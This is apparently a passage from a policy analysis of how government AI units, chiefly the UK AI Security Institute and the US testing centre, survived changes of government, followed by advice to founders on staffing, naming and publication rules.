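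The arrangement's greatest weakness is its informality. A formal transfer would come with an order, a budget and a named official whom Congress could question. Under an informal one, the White House can direct the centre's work while the Commerce Department remains answerable for it. The promised benefits have also been slow to appear, as the centre still receives $10 million a year.

The arrangement may not last. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House AI task force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The report is due around early February 2027 and could easily recommend moving the centre's work elsewhere.

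### AISI under three prime ministers

AISI was eight months old under that name when Labour won the July 2024 election. Keir Starmer's ministers kept the institute, although it had been a personal project of Sunak's, announced around his summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 they gave Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak's government had appointed, a new term as chair. Matt Clifford, who had organised the summit for Sunak, later wrote Labour's AI plan.

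The same month, Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State, changed the "S" in the name from "safety" to "security". The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

AISI's new name came three days after JD Vance, the US Vice President, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. AISI relied on American companies for models and on the American centre as a partner, so the new name probably had as much to do with the US government as with Labour. Four months later the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own centre, and the international network to which both bodies belong has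 since dropped the word too.

AISI seems to have lost fairly little by changing its name. In March 2025, less than a month after the announcement, it set out its approach to misuse and to loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In April it announced 20 grants from a "systemic safety" scheme it had opened under the old name. By February 2026 it was funding 60 projects on alignment, research into making AI systems do what people intend, through a scheme with £27 million in total. The government would probably not have paid for this work if it had wanted only a cyber security unit.

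Some work did lose standing. The Taskforce had recruited experts on social harms, including bias, in 2023. AISI still studies some effects on society, as in its 2026 partnership with Microsoft on "societal resilience", but a researcher interested mainly in discrimination would have had good reason to look for work elsewhere after February 2025.

AISI has changed directors about as often as the US centre. Adam Beaumont of GCHQ replaced Oliver Ilott in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI and had earlier worked for a Conservative cabinet minister. A Labour government was therefore employing a former Conservative adviser to run the institute a few months after the White House removed Burns because of his previous employer. Each British director who left was also replaced, though Beaumont was officially interim.

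Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in 2026 tested AISI less, because he came from the same party as Starmer. He has been a keen supporter so far, and his government increased AISI's funding in October.

It is less clear which department AISI and GDS now belong to. DSIT housed both when it set its budget for 2026–27, and in the spring its ministers were still deciding which of i.AI's tools to close. Since then, the Cabinet Office has announced Jade Leung's change of post at AISI, and the government's October plans have paired the institute with a culture and digital department. Burnham may therefore have moved some digital responsibilities, but neither announcement shows that AISI or GDS has left DSIT, their last confirmed home.

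### Explaining who survived

| Unit or group | Founded under | Change of government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDS and 18F | Obama | Trump, 2017 | Both continued |
| USDS | Obama | Trump, 2025 | Became the DOGE Service |
| 18F | Obama | Trump, 2025 | Closed in March 2025 |
| AI Talent Surge recruits | Biden | Trump, 2025 | Most gone by April 2025 |
| DHS AI Corps | Biden | Trump, 2025 | Reportedly disbanded by March 2026 |
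| The US centre | Biden | Trump, 2025 | Kept testing, with two new names and limits on publishing |
| AISI | Sunak | Starmer, 2024; Burnham, 2026 | Kept testing, with a new name and more money |
| i.AI | Sunak | Starmer, 2024 | Merged into GDS |

Neither AISI nor USDS had a law of its own, so legal status cannot explain the difference between them. It may help to explain why the US centre survived. Congress created NIST and funds the centre each year, so closing the centre would have involved more people than closing 18F did. This protected the centre's existence but not its director or its reports.

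Staff contracts explain how the Trump administration could dismiss people so fast, but not why it wanted to. AISI's researchers had little more job protection when Labour took office in July 2024. Nearly all of them had joined within the previous fifteen months, and British law then gave most employees no general right to claim unfair dismissal until they had worked for two years. Labour could have dismissed many of them at little legal risk, but it didn't want to, and Britain had no equivalent of DOGE looking for jobs to cut.

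In the US, too, party association is only a partial explanation. USDS was Obama's creation, yet under the first Trump administration it kept repairing services and began testing its new hiring method. In 2025, by contrast, Trump arrived with a plan to shrink the civil service and an ally who could use USDS to do it. Being linked to a rival party did more damage to the AI recruits, whose programme carried Biden's name, and to Burns, though the objection to him concerned a company.

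Usefulness to security agencies better explains why the testing units survived, since both study cyberattacks and weapons. AISI has close ties to GCHQ and the NCSC, which a new minister would have found awkward to break. But the June order in Washington gave a large part of the centre's subject to the NSA. Intelligence services can take over a unit's work if it matters to them, especially if they have more money and more staff with clearances. The AI Corps shows that working inside a security department doesn't guarantee a unit's survival either.

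Units in both countries had to accept a changed remit, among other concessions, to stay open. AISI gave up little of its actual work. The US centre accepted a commercial mission and a focus on China, but this protected it only temporarily, and a year later it lost its director and much of its freedom to publish. USDS lost the most, because although it kept its initials and its place near the President, the organisation that Obama founded effectively did not survive.

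The evidence is thin, because the ruling party has changed only once in Britain and once in the United States since the AI units began. The new government's plans seem to have mattered more than anything about the units themselves. Labour wanted AI expertise and did not object to the people who already had it. The Trump administration also wanted AI expertise, but it cut staff first and looked for technologists afterwards.

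### What a founder can do early

The election calendar is the easiest part to plan around. The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029. A federal recruit with a one-year probation has to start by January 2028 to finish it before then, and if hiring takes the current average of 87 days, the agency should advertise the job by late October 2027. For a post with a two-year trial period, the equivalent date was late October 2026, which has passed. Agencies that use direct hire may hire faster. Trump has ordered that probationers leave unless their agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest, so managers need to prepare the certification before the period ends.

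A founder should give permanent posts to the people who know how a test works and where its records are, and bring in visiting specialists on fixed terms. Staggering those terms would also help, because if half the visitors finish each year, an incoming government cannot empty the unit simply by not renewing one batch of contracts.

It also helps to get to know the opposition before it wins. Budd argued well for the centre, but he wrote his letter more than two weeks after the press reported the halt to publication, so he was asking officials to undo a decision they had already made. In Britain, senior civil servants can normally talk to opposition parties about the parties' plans before a general election. A testing unit could use those meetings to explain what it does and learn which parts of its work a new minister would dislike.

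The choice of leader needs the same care. Burns seems to have been well qualified, and a rule against hiring from AI companies would have excluded most people who can do the job. But Commerce apparently did not find out before he started whether the White House would accept him. A sponsor can settle that question privately and appoint a deputy who can run the unit if the White House changes its mind.

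A narrow name and remit draw less political opposition. Some American politicians associated "safety" with censorship, whereas few people object to measuring whether a model can break into a network. But a narrow remit may later be used to stop research on anything outside it, so the founding document should explicitly include the less popular risks, as AISI's does for loss of control.

A founder can also write down the rules on publication while the sponsor is still supportive. The policy might require the unit to publish a summary of every test within, for example, 60 days of a model's release, and require anyone who blocks a report to give written reasons. A later minister could cancel the policy, but only through a visible decision that MPs or senators could question.

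A later government cannot take back what the unit has already released. Inspect, AISI's testing software, is free for anyone to copy, so universities and other governments could keep using and improving it if a future minister closed the institute.
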